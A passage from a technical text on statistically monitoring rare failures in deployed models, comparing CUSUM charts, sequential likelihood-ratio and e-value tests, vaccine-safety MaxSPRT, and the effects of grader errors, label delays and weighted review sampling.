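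A fair comparison of the charts uses the same assumption about when the rise in the failure rate begins. If it begins just after a failure, the single-gap rule takes 10.5 failures to detect it and the CUSUM takes 2.9. If it begins at a random moment, the first failure usually ends a gap too long to trigger the single-gap rule, which then takes about 11.5 failures, compared with 4.0 for the CUSUM. Under either assumption, the CUSUM detects the rise about 75,000 outputs sooner.

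The sets method comes much closer, at 3.2 failures against 2.9. But for a threefold rise, even its best setting takes about 8 failures, while a CUSUM tuned to that rise takes 6.5. Sego, Woodall and Reynolds (2008) compared the CUSUM with the sets method and two modifications of it in *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates*. They found the CUSUM faster in all but a very few of the many conditions they tested.

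### Why a common formula overstates the lag

In the standing example, the formula from the first section, which people sometimes use to estimate a chart's lag, gives about three times the CUSUM's actual lag. The formula divides the logarithm of the average run length by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here ln(10 million) is 16.1 and the divergence is 0.00014 per output, so the estimate is 115,000 outputs.

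If the run length is counted in failures, the same formula gives ln(100)/1.40, or 3.3 failures, which is 33,000 outputs. The chart and the data are unchanged, but counting in failures divides the run length by 100,000, which lowers its logarithm by 11.5 and the estimate by 82,000 outputs.

The formula holds only when false alarms are so rare that this fixed difference no longer matters, but with a budget of 100 failures it matters a great deal. Counting in outputs gives the worse estimate because it treats every output as a chance for a false alarm, although the sum can cross the threshold only at a failure.

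The formula is reliable for estimating how many more outputs a stricter limit on false alarms requires. It gives 16,400 more for each tenfold reduction in false alarms. In the table of thresholds, going from one false alarm every 38 failures to one every 330, almost a ninefold reduction, adds 15,000.

### A comparison on hospital data

*Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) compared four charts at the same false-alarm rate: a p-chart, which plots the share of patients with an event in each batch (here 200 patients); a g-chart; an EWMA chart that gave each new patient a weight of 1%; and a CUSUM tuned to a doubling of the odds. At a baseline event rate of 1%, each chart ran for an average of about 14,400 patients before a false alarm. The table shows how many patients each chart needed on average to detect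 a rise.

| Rise in the event rate | p-chart | EWMA | CUSUM | g-chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 1,000 | 990 | 750 | never |
| From 1% to 3% | 600 | 350 | 320 | never |

The CUSUM's 750 patients would include about 15 events after the rise. Bourke's table, calculated separately, gives a close figure of 14.2 for a doubling with a similar run length.

The g-chart failed because its lower limit was zero. Setting the limit from the distribution of gaps would not have helped much at this baseline. The shortest possible gap, two events in successive patients, makes up 1% of all gaps, so a chart that signals only at that gap would give a false alarm every 10,000 patients. That is more often than the other charts, and it would still take 2,500 patients to detect the doubling. At a baseline of 1 in 100,000, far more gap lengths are shorter than the average, so the operator can make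 the limit as strict as they like.

Neuburger and colleagues also applied the charts to deaths after bowel-cancer surgery in one hospital, with about 30 operations a month and a baseline mortality of 3%. The CUSUM signalled in month 9, the EWMA in month 12 and the p-chart in month 13. The g-chart never signalled. This order matches the calculations, but data from one hospital are not enough to rank the charts, and nobody knows whether or when mortality rose.

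The p-chart is slow to show a rise in failures because it plots a point only at the end of each batch. A common rule of thumb is to make batches large enough to expect at least five events in each, which means 500,000 outputs at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If a rise begins at a random point in a batch, the operator waits an average of 250,000 outputs for the next point. Smaller batches shorten the wait, but many of them will contain no failures, which is the same problem that makes daily counts hard to use. Woodall makes the same objection to CUSUM charts of weekly or monthly counts, which are less efficient than a CUSUM updated after each case.

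Neuburger and colleagues compared the charts under conditions that favoured all of them. They assumed that the baseline was known exactly and did not vary with the season or the patients, and that any rise began when monitoring did. When they moved the start of the rise in a further check, the results changed little.

### Counting outputs or measuring gaps

The per-output chart is called a Bernoulli CUSUM, and the version that updates once per failure is a geometric CUSUM. The geometric version is easy to run by hand because its score can be measured in outputs. With Bourke's recommended settings, scaled to the standing example, the chart adds 28,100 to the score at each failure and subtracts the length of the gap that just ended. It resets a negative score to zero and signals when the score exceeds 46,700.

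In an invented stream, the failure rate rises after the third gap:

| Gap in outputs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 0 + 28,100 − 130,000 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 0 + 28,100 − 8,000 | 20,100 |
| 95,000 | 20,100 + 28,100 − 95,000 | 0 |
| 12,000 | 0 + 28,100 − 12,000 | 16,100 |
| 5,000 | 16,100 + 28,100 − 5,000 | 39,200 |
| 14,000 | 39,200 + 28,100 − 14,000 | 53,300 (signal) |

The second gap is short, but the long one after it returns the score to zero. Three short gaps in a row are enough to trigger a signal. The textbook formula would add 25,600 per failure, the number of clean outputs that cancel one failure on the per-output chart. Bourke found that slightly larger values are better when a chart has been running for a while. The gain is only 0.3% here, but it reaches 10.5% for a rise of one half and a budget of 25 failures.

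Chang and Gan (2001), in *Cumulative Sum Charts for High Yield Processes*, proved that the Bernoulli and geometric CUSUMs are equivalent. If their thresholds and starting values correspond, both charts signal at the same output for every sequence of failures. The gaps between failures contain the same information as the individual outputs. Monitoring the gaps therefore gives no earlier warning than counting failures, as was also true of EDDM's average gap.

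Yet the same paper and a second by the same researchers in 2007 concluded that the geometric chart was more sensitive. In *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues traced this mistake to the charts' starting values. In one comparison, both charts ran for about 30,000 items before a false alarm when the defect rate did not change. When the rate rose from 3 to 18 per 10,000 items, the Bernoulli chart took an average of 1,514 items to signal and the geometric chart took 1,018.

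Both charts started at zero, but a geometric chart at zero is in the same state as a Bernoulli chart that has just recorded a defect, so the geometric chart began almost one defect ahead. A Bernoulli chart with the matching starting value and threshold also takes 1,018 items.

The advantage disappears once the charts have been running for some time. Saccucci and colleagues calculated the exact lags for a similar pair of charts under those conditions as 1,439 items for the geometric chart and 1,434 for the Bernoulli chart. The 2007 paper had reported 1,331 for the geometric chart, but Saccucci and colleagues could not reproduce that figure with 500,000 simulated runs and attribute it to a faulty simulation.

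The choice between the versions is therefore a matter of convenience. At 100,000 outputs a day and the baseline failure rate, the geometric chart needs one update a day, while the Bernoulli chart needs 100,000. The Bernoulli chart is easier to automate and suits an operator who also wants to detect drops in the failure rate.

A head start is useful when a chart begins or restarts. Saccucci and colleagues recommend starting the sum at half the threshold, as the chemical company DuPont did on most of the more than 100,000 CUSUMs it ran daily. In the standing example, the threshold is 5.84, so the sum starts at 2.92. If the failure rate is already ten times the baseline when the chart starts, the head start cuts the lag from 4.0 failures to 2.7. If nothing is wrong, the average wait for the first false alarm falls only from 100 failures to 98. The head start therefore suits a new model version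 or the days after a repair that may not have worked. It doesn't help detect a fault that appears months later, because the sum will have long since returned to zero.

### Estimating the baseline

All of these calculations assume that the baseline rate is known. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* shows how much the results depend on that rate by running a CUSUM on the birth records from the first section with three different baselines. With a baseline of 0.7%, the actual rate in the records, the CUSUM gives no signal. With 2%, it repeatedly signals that the hospital is doing better than expected, and with 0.1%, that it is doing worse.

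An operator has to estimate the baseline from the few past failures available. After 30 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 1.43 times the estimate. After 100, it still runs from 0.81 to 1.22 times.

Suppose the operator estimates the baseline at 1 in 100,000 from 30 failures and sets the threshold at 5.84. The next table shows what happens if the estimate is wrong.

| True baseline, relative to the estimate | Outputs per false alarm |
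|---|---|
| 0.67 | 36 million |
| 0.8 | 20 million |
| 1 | 10 million |
| 1.2 | 5.6 million |
| 1.43 | 3.3 million |

The run length is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the true baseline rate. If the true rate is at the top of the interval, false alarms are three times as frequent as planned, and the operator may mistake them for real deterioration.

Neuburger and colleagues cite earlier research in which gap-based charts were less affected by a poorly estimated baseline than the CUSUM was. A geometric CUSUM with matching settings cannot have this advantage, since it signals at the same outputs as the Bernoulli version. The single-gap rule does have it, because its run length falls only with the square of the baseline. If the true baseline were 1.43 times the estimate, the rule would raise a false alarm every 4.9 million outputs. It would still need more than ten failures to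 detect a tenfold rise.

A better remedy is to design the CUSUM for the top of the interval. If the baseline could be as high as 1.43 in 100,000, a rise to 1 in 10,000 is only sevenfold. In Bourke's table, a chart designed for a sevenfold rise, with 150 failures between false alarms, has a lag of 4.9 failures, or 49,000 outputs at the raised rate. At the higher baseline, 150 failures take about 10.5 million outputs, so the chart still stays within the budget. Designing for that baseline adds about 9,000 outputs to the lag.

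The operator can narrow the interval as more failures arrive. But if the operator re-estimates the baseline from all recent data, a failure rate that rises slowly enough will raise the baseline with it and never trigger a signal. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the estimate fixed between reviews and excluding any period under investigation.

### Choosing the size of the rise

A CUSUM also needs a value for p1, and nobody knows in advance how large a rise will be. The chart tuned to a tenfold rise still detects smaller ones, but slowly. If the failure rate only doubles, that chart takes about 24 failures, or 1.2 million outputs, to signal. A chart tuned to a doubling takes 12.6 failures, or 630,000 outputs, and the single-gap rule takes 50 failures, or 2.5 million outputs. After a tenfold rise, the chart tuned to a doubling usually takes five to seven failures, compared with four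 for the chart tuned to a tenfold rise.

These figures support tuning to the smallest rise that would matter, since any CUSUM soon detects a large one. An operator who wants to detect both small and large rises quickly can run two charts, each with half the allowed false-alarm rate. According to Bourke's table, the lags are then 4.4 failures (44,000 outputs) for a tenfold rise and 15.5 failures (775,000 outputs) for a doubling.

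Adaptive charts estimate the new rate from the data. Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*, present one for pairs of linked events, such as failures of two components on the same circuit board. Whenever the sum returns to zero, the chart starts a new estimate of how far the rate has risen:

estimated rise = (22.05 + N)/(21 + T)

N is the number of gaps since the last return to zero, and T is their total length, measured in average baseline gaps. The estimate starts at 1.05, a rise of 5%, and never goes below that. The chart uses this estimate in place of p1/p0 to judge the next gap. The estimate excludes that gap, because including it would make chance variation look like evidence of a rise.

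The simulations allowed an average of 200 time units between false alarms. When the average time to each event fell from 5 units to 1 for both components, the adaptive chart signalled after 5.4 time units, while a chart that judged each new observation alone took 16. When it fell only to 2.5, they took 23 and 99. But the simulations did not include an ordinary CUSUM with a well-chosen or badly chosen p1, so they do not show how much the adaptation itself adds. Much of the gain may come from adding up evidence across observations.

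The numbers 22.05 and 21 also make the estimate slow to change. After five gaps at ten times the baseline rate, it has risen only to 1.26. So for the first few failures, the chart behaves like one tuned to a small rise. Smaller starting numbers would make the estimate adapt faster but also make it noisier. The method also needs a known baseline, so it removes only one of the two unknowns.

### Failures that come in clusters

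The run lengths above assume that failures are independent. Bourke tested the effect of less even spacing by modelling the gaps between failures with a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter controls how uneven the gaps are. A shape of 1 gives the gaps of independent failures, and lower values give many short gaps and a few very long ones.

A CUSUM was designed to detect a doubling, with 100 failures between false alarms. A shape of 0.8 cut that run length to 44 failures, and a shape of 0.6 cut it to 20. The lag after a real doubling hardly changed. A shape of 1.2, which means the gaps are more regular than chance, raised the run length to 241 failures.

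Clustered failures are hard to recognise from a short record. When failures are independent, the standard deviation of the gaps between them should be about equal to the mean, but with only 30 gaps the ratio of the two has a standard error of about 18%. With a shape of 0.8, the standard deviation is 26% larger than the mean, so an operator could easily miss clustering that more than doubles the number of false alarms.

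Woodall wrote in 2006 that many questions about how to adjust charts for extra variation were unresolved. Bourke advises against using the published settings when the shape is below 1. The operator can instead simulate a stream with the same kind of clustering as the stored failures and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. Counting at most one failure per user session, as with the slow EWMA chart, removes some clusters before they reach the chart, but it does not help when many users run into the same temporary problem on the same afternoon. The chart then correctly signals that failures have become more frequent, even if the rate is back to normal by the time someone investigates.

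## Testing a failure rate against a tolerable limit

A control chart detects rises in the failure rate, so it does not flag a failure that has occurred at a constant rate since release, even if that rate is 1 in 10,000 and the operator can tolerate only 1 in 100,000. The operator has to compare the model's failure record with the tolerable limit instead.

### What a clean record rules out

At a failure rate of p, the chance of n outputs without a failure is about e^(−np), which is 5% when np is 3. After n clean outputs, an operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It takes 30,000 clean outputs to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 300,000 to exclude 1 in 100,000. Every failure along the way raises the requirement:

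| Failures seen | Outputs needed to exclude 1 in 10,000 | Outputs needed to exclude 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 1.05 million |

A model that meets the limit can easily fail this check. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing 300,000 outputs without a failure. Its rate would have to be a tenth of the limit for that chance to reach 74%.

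A short record often can't show whether a model's failure rate is within the tolerable limit. One failure in the first 100,000 outputs is compatible with rates from about 0.05 to 4.7 per 100,000, so the model may be well within the limit or far outside it. The operator has to decide in advance whether a model stays in service while the record is too short to tell.

### The cost of repeated checks

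The 95% applies to a single check planned in advance. It does not apply if an operator waits for any run of 300,000 clean outputs and restarts the count after each failure. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, about one in twenty gaps between failures is at least that long, so the operator will see such a run after about 1.9 million outputs on average. A model that fails at twice the limit will also produce one, after about 20 million outputs on average.

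Alarms have the same problem. Suppose the operator calculates a 95% lower bound on the rate after every failure and raises an alarm if it is above the limit. For a model exactly at the limit, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% by the fifth failure and 19% by the tenth. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

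Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated checking with a biased coin and a lower bound that should fail 10% of the time. The bound failed at that rate when they checked it once. When they recalculated it as the sample grew from 20 to 1,000 tosses, more than 10% of runs soon had at least one false alarm. Dividing the 10% among the checks restores the guarantee but makes the bounds looser than necessary, because successive checks share most of their data.

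### Evidence as a running bet

A sequential likelihood-ratio test avoids this problem. It tracks a number E, which starts at 1 and measures the evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 (p1) rather than the tolerable 1 in 100,000 (p0). Each failure multiplies E by 10, and each clean output multiplies it by about 0.99991. These are the CUSUM's steps without the logarithms, but E has no floor, unlike the CUSUM.

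The alarm sounds when E reaches 100, which in practice takes at least three failures. Three are enough if they occur within about the first 25,600 outputs, and four are enough within the first 51,200.

E behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that the failure rate is above the limit. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, each output multiplies E by an average of p0 × (p1/p0) + (1 − p0) × (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) = 1, so the bet is fair. At lower rates, the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding 100 units. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the test runs and however often anyone checks it. The actual chance is about half that, because the failure that triggers the alarm usually carries E well past 100.

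A model released with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would trigger this alarm after about four failures, or 39,000 outputs. The guarantee holds if each output's chance of failing, given everything before it, is within the limit, even when outputs aren't independent. A user who repeats a successful attack breaks that condition.

The test can also miss a model that is moderately over the limit. At 2 failures per 100,000, twice the limit, clean outputs reduce E faster than failures raise it, and the chance of E ever reaching 100 is below 10%. The true rate has to be about 3.9 times the limit before E grows on average. A second test tuned to twice the limit can help if we track the average of the two tests' E values, which is still a fair bet. The average detects a rate of twice the limit after about 1.4 million outputs, and it needs only about half a failure more than the first test alone to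 detect a rate ten times the limit.

### Faults that begin late

The test suits a fault that was there from the start. If the fault begins later, the earlier good record delays detection, because nothing stops E from falling before the fault appears. For example, if a model produces 100,000 outputs a day and its failure rate is exactly at the limit for 30 days, a tenfold rise in that rate then takes about 147 failures, or 15 days, to trigger the alarm.

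*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new test at every output and combining their values. Taking the largest value gives a CUSUM, and summing them gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. In either version, if the alarm sounds when the combined value reaches A, the average run length is at least A outputs.

A budget of one false alarm per 10 million outputs sets the threshold at 10 million. The version that follows the largest test would then need about 11 failures to detect a tenfold rise. The sum needs between four and five, because the many recently started tests already add up to about 11,000 in quiet periods, so the sum has to grow only about 900-fold to reach the threshold. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when nobody can calculate the exact threshold for a CUSUM. The CUSUM in the previous section needed only 4.0 failures because its threshold was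 calculated exactly, assuming independent failures and a known rate.

Controlling the average run length still allows a series of false alarms over the years. An operator who wants to keep the 1% lifetime guarantee can start a new test each day, each with a starting stake smaller than 1, so that the stakes add up to no more than 1. Shin and colleagues note that the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs. If the stakes shrink with the square of the day number, a tenfold rise on day 100 takes about 11 failures to detect, and one on day 1,000 takes about 14. The single test would need about 480 failures to detect the rise on day 100, so the daily tests keep the lifetime guarantee with a fairly short delay.

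### Tracking a model's risk

An operator needs more than an alarm to estimate the failure rate. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each output, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. It can be built by running a betting test against every possible rate and dropping each rate once its test reaches 20 times its starting stake. After 10 failures in a million outputs, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 1.84 per 100,000. A confidence sequence with bets spread over rates around 1 per 100,000 gives an interval from 0.34 to 2.2. This interval is about 40% wider, but it remains valid however often the operator checks it.

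Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to separate harmful changes in a model's inputs from harmless ones. They first calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate from labelled examples collected before release. During use, they update a lower bound on the average error rate so far, and they raise an alarm when it exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was shown blurred, shifted or scribbled-over ones in batches of 50, with a tolerated performance drop of 10 percentage points. Over 50 runs, only shifting the digits consistently reduced performance by more than this, although shifted digits look the least damaged to a person. In another experiment, on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently reduced performance by more than the tolerated 5 points.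 A detector that reacts to any change in the inputs would probably have raised alarms about the harmless versions too.

These tolerances are thousands of times larger than the limits for rare failures. In the simulations, the benchmark came from 1,000 labelled examples, and the allowance for its error alone was about 2.5 percentage points, or 2,500 times a rate of 1 in 100,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas say the method also works with a fixed limit, which removes the need for a benchmark. They also found that bounds that account for the actual variance detect harm sooner. Bernstein's inequality has the same advantage when failures are sparse.

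The method is still slow to detect late faults because it tracks the average since monitoring began. Suppose the limit is 2 failures per 100,000 and a model has failed at a rate of 1 per 100,000 for 30 days. If the rate rises to 10 per 100,000, the average takes almost four days to cross the limit, and the test needs more time to rule out chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a separate test at each time point, an idea that Shin and colleagues later developed. A related method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) detects harmful changes sooner the more they raise the model's expected loss.

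### Adverse events after vaccination

Vaccine safety researchers have the most experience of testing for rare harms in products already in use. Clinical trials are too small to reveal the rarest reactions, so researchers monitor health records after approval. According to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health-care organisations, has monitored records in near real time since 2005.

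Its usual method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula. If c is the number of events so far and μ the number expected under the tolerable rate, the evidence is:

LLR = μ − c + c·ln(c/μ)

The formula applies when c is greater than μ. It compares the tolerable rate with the higher rate that best fits the data, so there is no need to choose p1. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, μ is 0.6 for the first 60,000 outputs. Four failures in those outputs give an LLR of 4.2, and three give 2.4.

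MaxSPRT picks the best-fitting failure rate after seeing the data. This inflates the likelihood ratio, so the test needs a higher threshold than one with a rate fixed in advance. The threshold also depends on how long surveillance will last, so researchers must set the end date beforehand. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, a likelihood ratio of 20 would be enough with a fixed rate. MaxSPRT with a maximum of 100 expected events requires a likelihood ratio of 52 (a log-likelihood ratio of 3.95).

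The table converts Kulldorff and Silva's exact results for that threshold into numbers of outputs. The 100 expected events correspond to 10 million outputs, and the failure rate is above the tolerable limit from the start.

| True rate, relative to the limit | Chance of a signal within 10 million outputs | Average outputs to a signal | The same, if a signal needs at least three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
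| 1.5 times | 98% | 3.0 million | 2.9 million |
| 2 times | over 99.9% | 930,000 | 887,000 |
| 3 times | over 99.9% | 292,000 | 282,000 |
| 10 times | over 99.9% | 31,000 | 34,000 |

The last column shows the effect of requiring a minimum number of failures before MaxSPRT can signal, as Kulldorff and Silva recommend. Without this minimum, a single failure within about the first 700 outputs would trigger a signal. Kulldorff and Silva consider one event too few in vaccine surveillance. Requiring three to six events allows a lower threshold later, which detects small excesses sooner, but it slightly delays detection of very large ones. In separate work, Silva and Kulldorff advise testing whenever new data arrive.

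MaxSPRT needs fewer failures than the simple test to detect a late fault. After 30 days with the failure rate exactly at the limit, it would take about 19 failures to signal a tenfold rise, compared with 147 for the simple test. A good record still dilutes a later excess, but it cannot build up a large negative score, because the best-fitting rate never falls below the limit.

In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied MaxSPRT to the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. They tested past data month by month, as if the vaccination campaign were still running. For myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, the test signalled on data up to 30 September 2021, after 11 cases in people aged 18 to 39 who had received a first dose of an mRNA vaccine, 6.9 times the expected number. The Korean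 authorities recognised the link on 14 March 2022, more than five months later.

The comparison probably makes the test look better than it is. Reports from abroad had already alerted Korean doctors to myocarditis, so they may have diagnosed it more readily, and Jeong and colleagues concede that this could have strengthened the signal. They also tested many combinations of age, vaccine type and dose without adjusting for the number of combinations. However, a control condition with no known link to vaccination, an inflammation of the colon, produced no signal in any group, which is reassuring.

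The failure rate measured at an alarm is usually too high, because the test stops when the count is unusually high. Among people aged 18 to 39 who had a third dose of an mRNA vaccine, the signal for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) came after four cases, 9.3 times the expected number. By the end of the study there were 13 cases, only 2.5 times the expected number. An operator who reports a failure rate should therefore estimate it from outputs produced after the alarm.

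If the limit depends on a background rate, an error in that rate carries over to the test, as it does with a CUSUM's baseline. When the Datalink's researchers tested their system, an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to long-term trends in the recorded seizure rate, which were probably due to better data collection. A fixed limit such as 1 in 100,000 avoids this problem.

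### Uses on language models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply such tests to language models, though mostly to failures far more common than 1 in 100,000. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to cases where people can check only a few outputs. Another model judges the rest, and the checked outputs are used to correct its average error. In one of the paper's tests, the judge is a language model. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the judge is, but a small checked sample will rarely contain a 1-in-100,000 failure, so the correction is unlikely to reveal failures that the judge misses.

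*Who Drifted* (2026) compares ways to detect changes in the judge itself. It describes a rolling z-test, which compares recent scores with a fixed benchmark, as the industry's default. The z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A betting test on the same observations stayed within its false-alarm limit and found every change that could be detected with the check examples it had. A calibrated test related to CUSUM also kept false alarms low, but it missed a subtle change that made the judge more lenient.

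Zhou and colleagues test whether a model's performance falls below a threshold for any group that makes up more than a minimum share of inputs. The auditor can use earlier results to choose each new test case and can stop at any time. In their tests, 20 observations were sometimes enough to reach a conclusion, which is possible when a suspect group fails often. An audit that finds no weakness is evidence in the model's favour only to the extent that the auditor would have found one if it existed. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing certifies the whole model only if the auditor's strategy is sure to find a failing group eventually if one exists.

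E-valuator, a 2025 method that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes, tests a single answer while the model is still producing it. It uses scores from a second model after each step and raises an alarm when the evidence that the answer will be wrong reaches a threshold. Its guarantee covers false alarms only within one answer, so a service with 100,000 outputs a day and a 1% false-alarm rate per answer could have up to 1,000 false alarms a day.

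### Choosing the limit

None of these tests determines what rate is tolerable. In the Korean study, the null hypothesis allowed some excess risk, and the researchers took the margin for each condition from an earlier American study, which had based it on severity and background incidence. An AI model's operator could also set limits by severity, but it has an obvious conflict of interest if it alone decides. At the least, the limit has to be fixed before the data arrive, because someone choosing it afterwards could find a limit that almost any record would satisfy.

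A limit stated as a rate also permits more harm as traffic grows. For serious harms, it makes more sense to limit the expected number of cases per year and work out the rate from that.

As such limits get stricter, an operator soon cannot verify them by waiting. By the rule of three, verifying a limit of one expected case a year takes three years without a case, regardless of traffic. If the harm is so grave that even a 1% chance of one case in a year is too much, the operator would need 300 years without a case.

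When even one case is intolerable, the first confirmed failure breaks the limit, so no further test is needed. Kulldorff and Silva's objection to acting on a single event is weaker here. A case of myocarditis after vaccination may be a coincidence, because unvaccinated people get myocarditis too, but a harmful output always comes from the model. The operator can therefore decide in advance what to switch off after the first case, which limits further harm but doesn't prevent the first.

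Near misses can provide earlier evidence. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a model's attempts to produce a certain kind of dangerous output. At 100,000 outputs a day, a limit of one unblocked case a year corresponds to one attempt in 365,000 outputs. About 1.1 million outputs without an attempt, or eleven days of traffic, would then be enough to exclude a higher rate. This calculation depends on the 99% figure being accurate, which someone has to check separately by looking for attempts that the filter let through.

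## Labels, false flags and reporting delays

An operator who counts blocked attempts relies on the filter to recognise them. Control charts and sequential tests similarly rely on labels, which are judgements of whether particular outputs were failures. In practice, some labels are wrong and labels can arrive months late, but the calculations so far assumed that every label was correct and immediate.

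### Where labels come from

On a busy service, most labels come from automated graders. These programs, often language models, flag outputs that look like failures. People may review the flagged outputs or a random sample. Users complain about some failures, and a few are discovered only when someone outside the company notices the damage.

Each of these sources has gaps. A grader mostly catches the kinds of failure its developers had in mind. Users report answers that annoy them, but a user who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them has no reason to report it. Human review is slow and expensive. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* estimates that labelling 0.5% of the roughly 500 million tweets posted each day would cost $50,000 a day and require about 350 people.

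The time from the start of a fault to a response is therefore:

total lag = wait for enough failures + time to recognise them + time to act

At 100,000 outputs a day, a CUSUM chart needs about ten hours to collect the four failures that reveal a tenfold rise. If recognising each failure takes a week, detection takes more than seven days, and a faster chart could save only a few hours.

Late labels can also mislead an operator about when a fault began. Suppose a search of old records in September finds 20 failures from June. A chart that dates failures by their discovery will show a sudden rise in September. Dating each failure by when the model produced the output avoids this, but the most recent weeks will then always look too good, because nobody has found all of their failures yet. The operator has to leave the newest outputs off the chart until most of their labels have arrived.

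### False flags outnumber failures

Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good outputs. At the baseline rate, 100,000 outputs contain one failure on average, so the grader produces 0.9 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Under 1% of its flags are correct. If failures rise tenfold, it produces 9 correct flags and still about 100 false ones, so the total number of flags rises by only 8%, from 100.9 to 109.

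A CUSUM chart tuned to this small rise, with the usual rate of one false alarm per 10 million outputs, takes about 820,000 outputs to signal, compared with 40,000 when every label is correct. By then the model has produced about 80 failures. The common shortcut again overestimates the lag, at 1.46 million outputs.

The chart also works only if the grader's false-flag rate is extremely stable. If users began asking more questions about chemistry and false flags rose from 100 to 108 per 100,000, the chart would respond just as it does to a tenfold rise in failures.

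An operator who knows both of the grader's error rates can try to correct for them:

failure rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

After the rise, this gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the grader wrongly flags 1.01 good outputs in 1,000 instead of 1, the formula gives a baseline failure rate of 2.1 per 100,000, about twice the true value.

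The formula also assumes that failures become more common without changing in kind. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies detection without true labels under a similar assumption, label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the inputs within each class look the same as before. A new kind of failure breaks this assumption. If the grader misses it, the catch rate falls as failures increase, and the flag rate may not change.

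### A second check on the flags

At 100,000 outputs a day, the grader flags about 100, few enough for a second, stricter automatic check. This check keeps 90% of the real failures and 1% of the false flags. The next table shows its effect on a CUSUM chart that stays within the same budget.

| What the chart counts | Share that are real failures, at baseline | Increase after the tenfold rise | Average lag |
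|---|---|---|---|
| All failures, perfectly labelled | 100% | 10-fold | 40,000 outputs |
| Flags from the first grader | 0.9% | 1.08-fold | 820,000 outputs |
| Flags that pass an automatic second check | 45% | 5-fold | 70,000 outputs |
| Flags that a person confirms | 100% | 10-fold | 44,000 outputs |

Adding the automatic check cuts the lag by more than 90%, even though the whole system then catches only 81% of failures. When failures are rare, false flags add far more delay than misses do. A single grader that caught only half of all failures, but wrongly flagged just 1 in 100,000 good outputs, would need about 120,000 outputs.

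These figures assume that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both graders use the same language model, both may wrongly flag the same harmless outputs, and the second check will remove fewer false flags. A human reviewer who wrongly confirms 1 in 100 false flags also adds about one false failure a day to the count, slightly more than the 0.9 real ones.

A second check can't recover failures that the first grader never flagged. If all the added failures are of a new kind that the grader misses, the counts in the last three rows do not increase, and those charts signal only by chance.

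### Random and weighted samples

To find out what a grader misses, someone has to review outputs it did not flag. Suppose people read a random 1% of all outputs, or 1,000 a day. Finding any given number of failures then takes 100 times as long, so the four failures the CUSUM needs would take 4 million outputs, or 40 days.

The operator can shorten this delay by acting on the first failure in the sample. At the baseline rate, this causes one false alarm per 10 million outputs, which is exactly the budget. After the tenfold rise, detection takes 1 million outputs on average. This method is slower than a chart of raw flags and requires ten times as much reviewing as checking every flag, but it works just as well when the grader misses the new failures completely.

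In weighted sampling, reviewers check suspicious outputs at a higher rate than the rest. For example, they might read every flagged output and a random 1% of the others. A plain count would then understate the unflagged failures, so each failure found is weighted by 1 divided by its chance of selection. A flagged failure counts as 1 and an unflagged one as 100. On average, the weighted total equals the true number of failures, however poorly the grader flags them, as long as every output had some chance of selection and the reviewers judge correctly.

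The weighted total is right on average but can be far off in any one period. At the baseline rate, a period of 10 million outputs contains about 100 failures, and the grader flags 90 of them. Reviewers find one of the other ten in only about one period in ten, so the estimate is usually near 90 and occasionally near 190. Its standard deviation is 33 failures, well below the 95 for a purely random sample of the same size (110,000 outputs).

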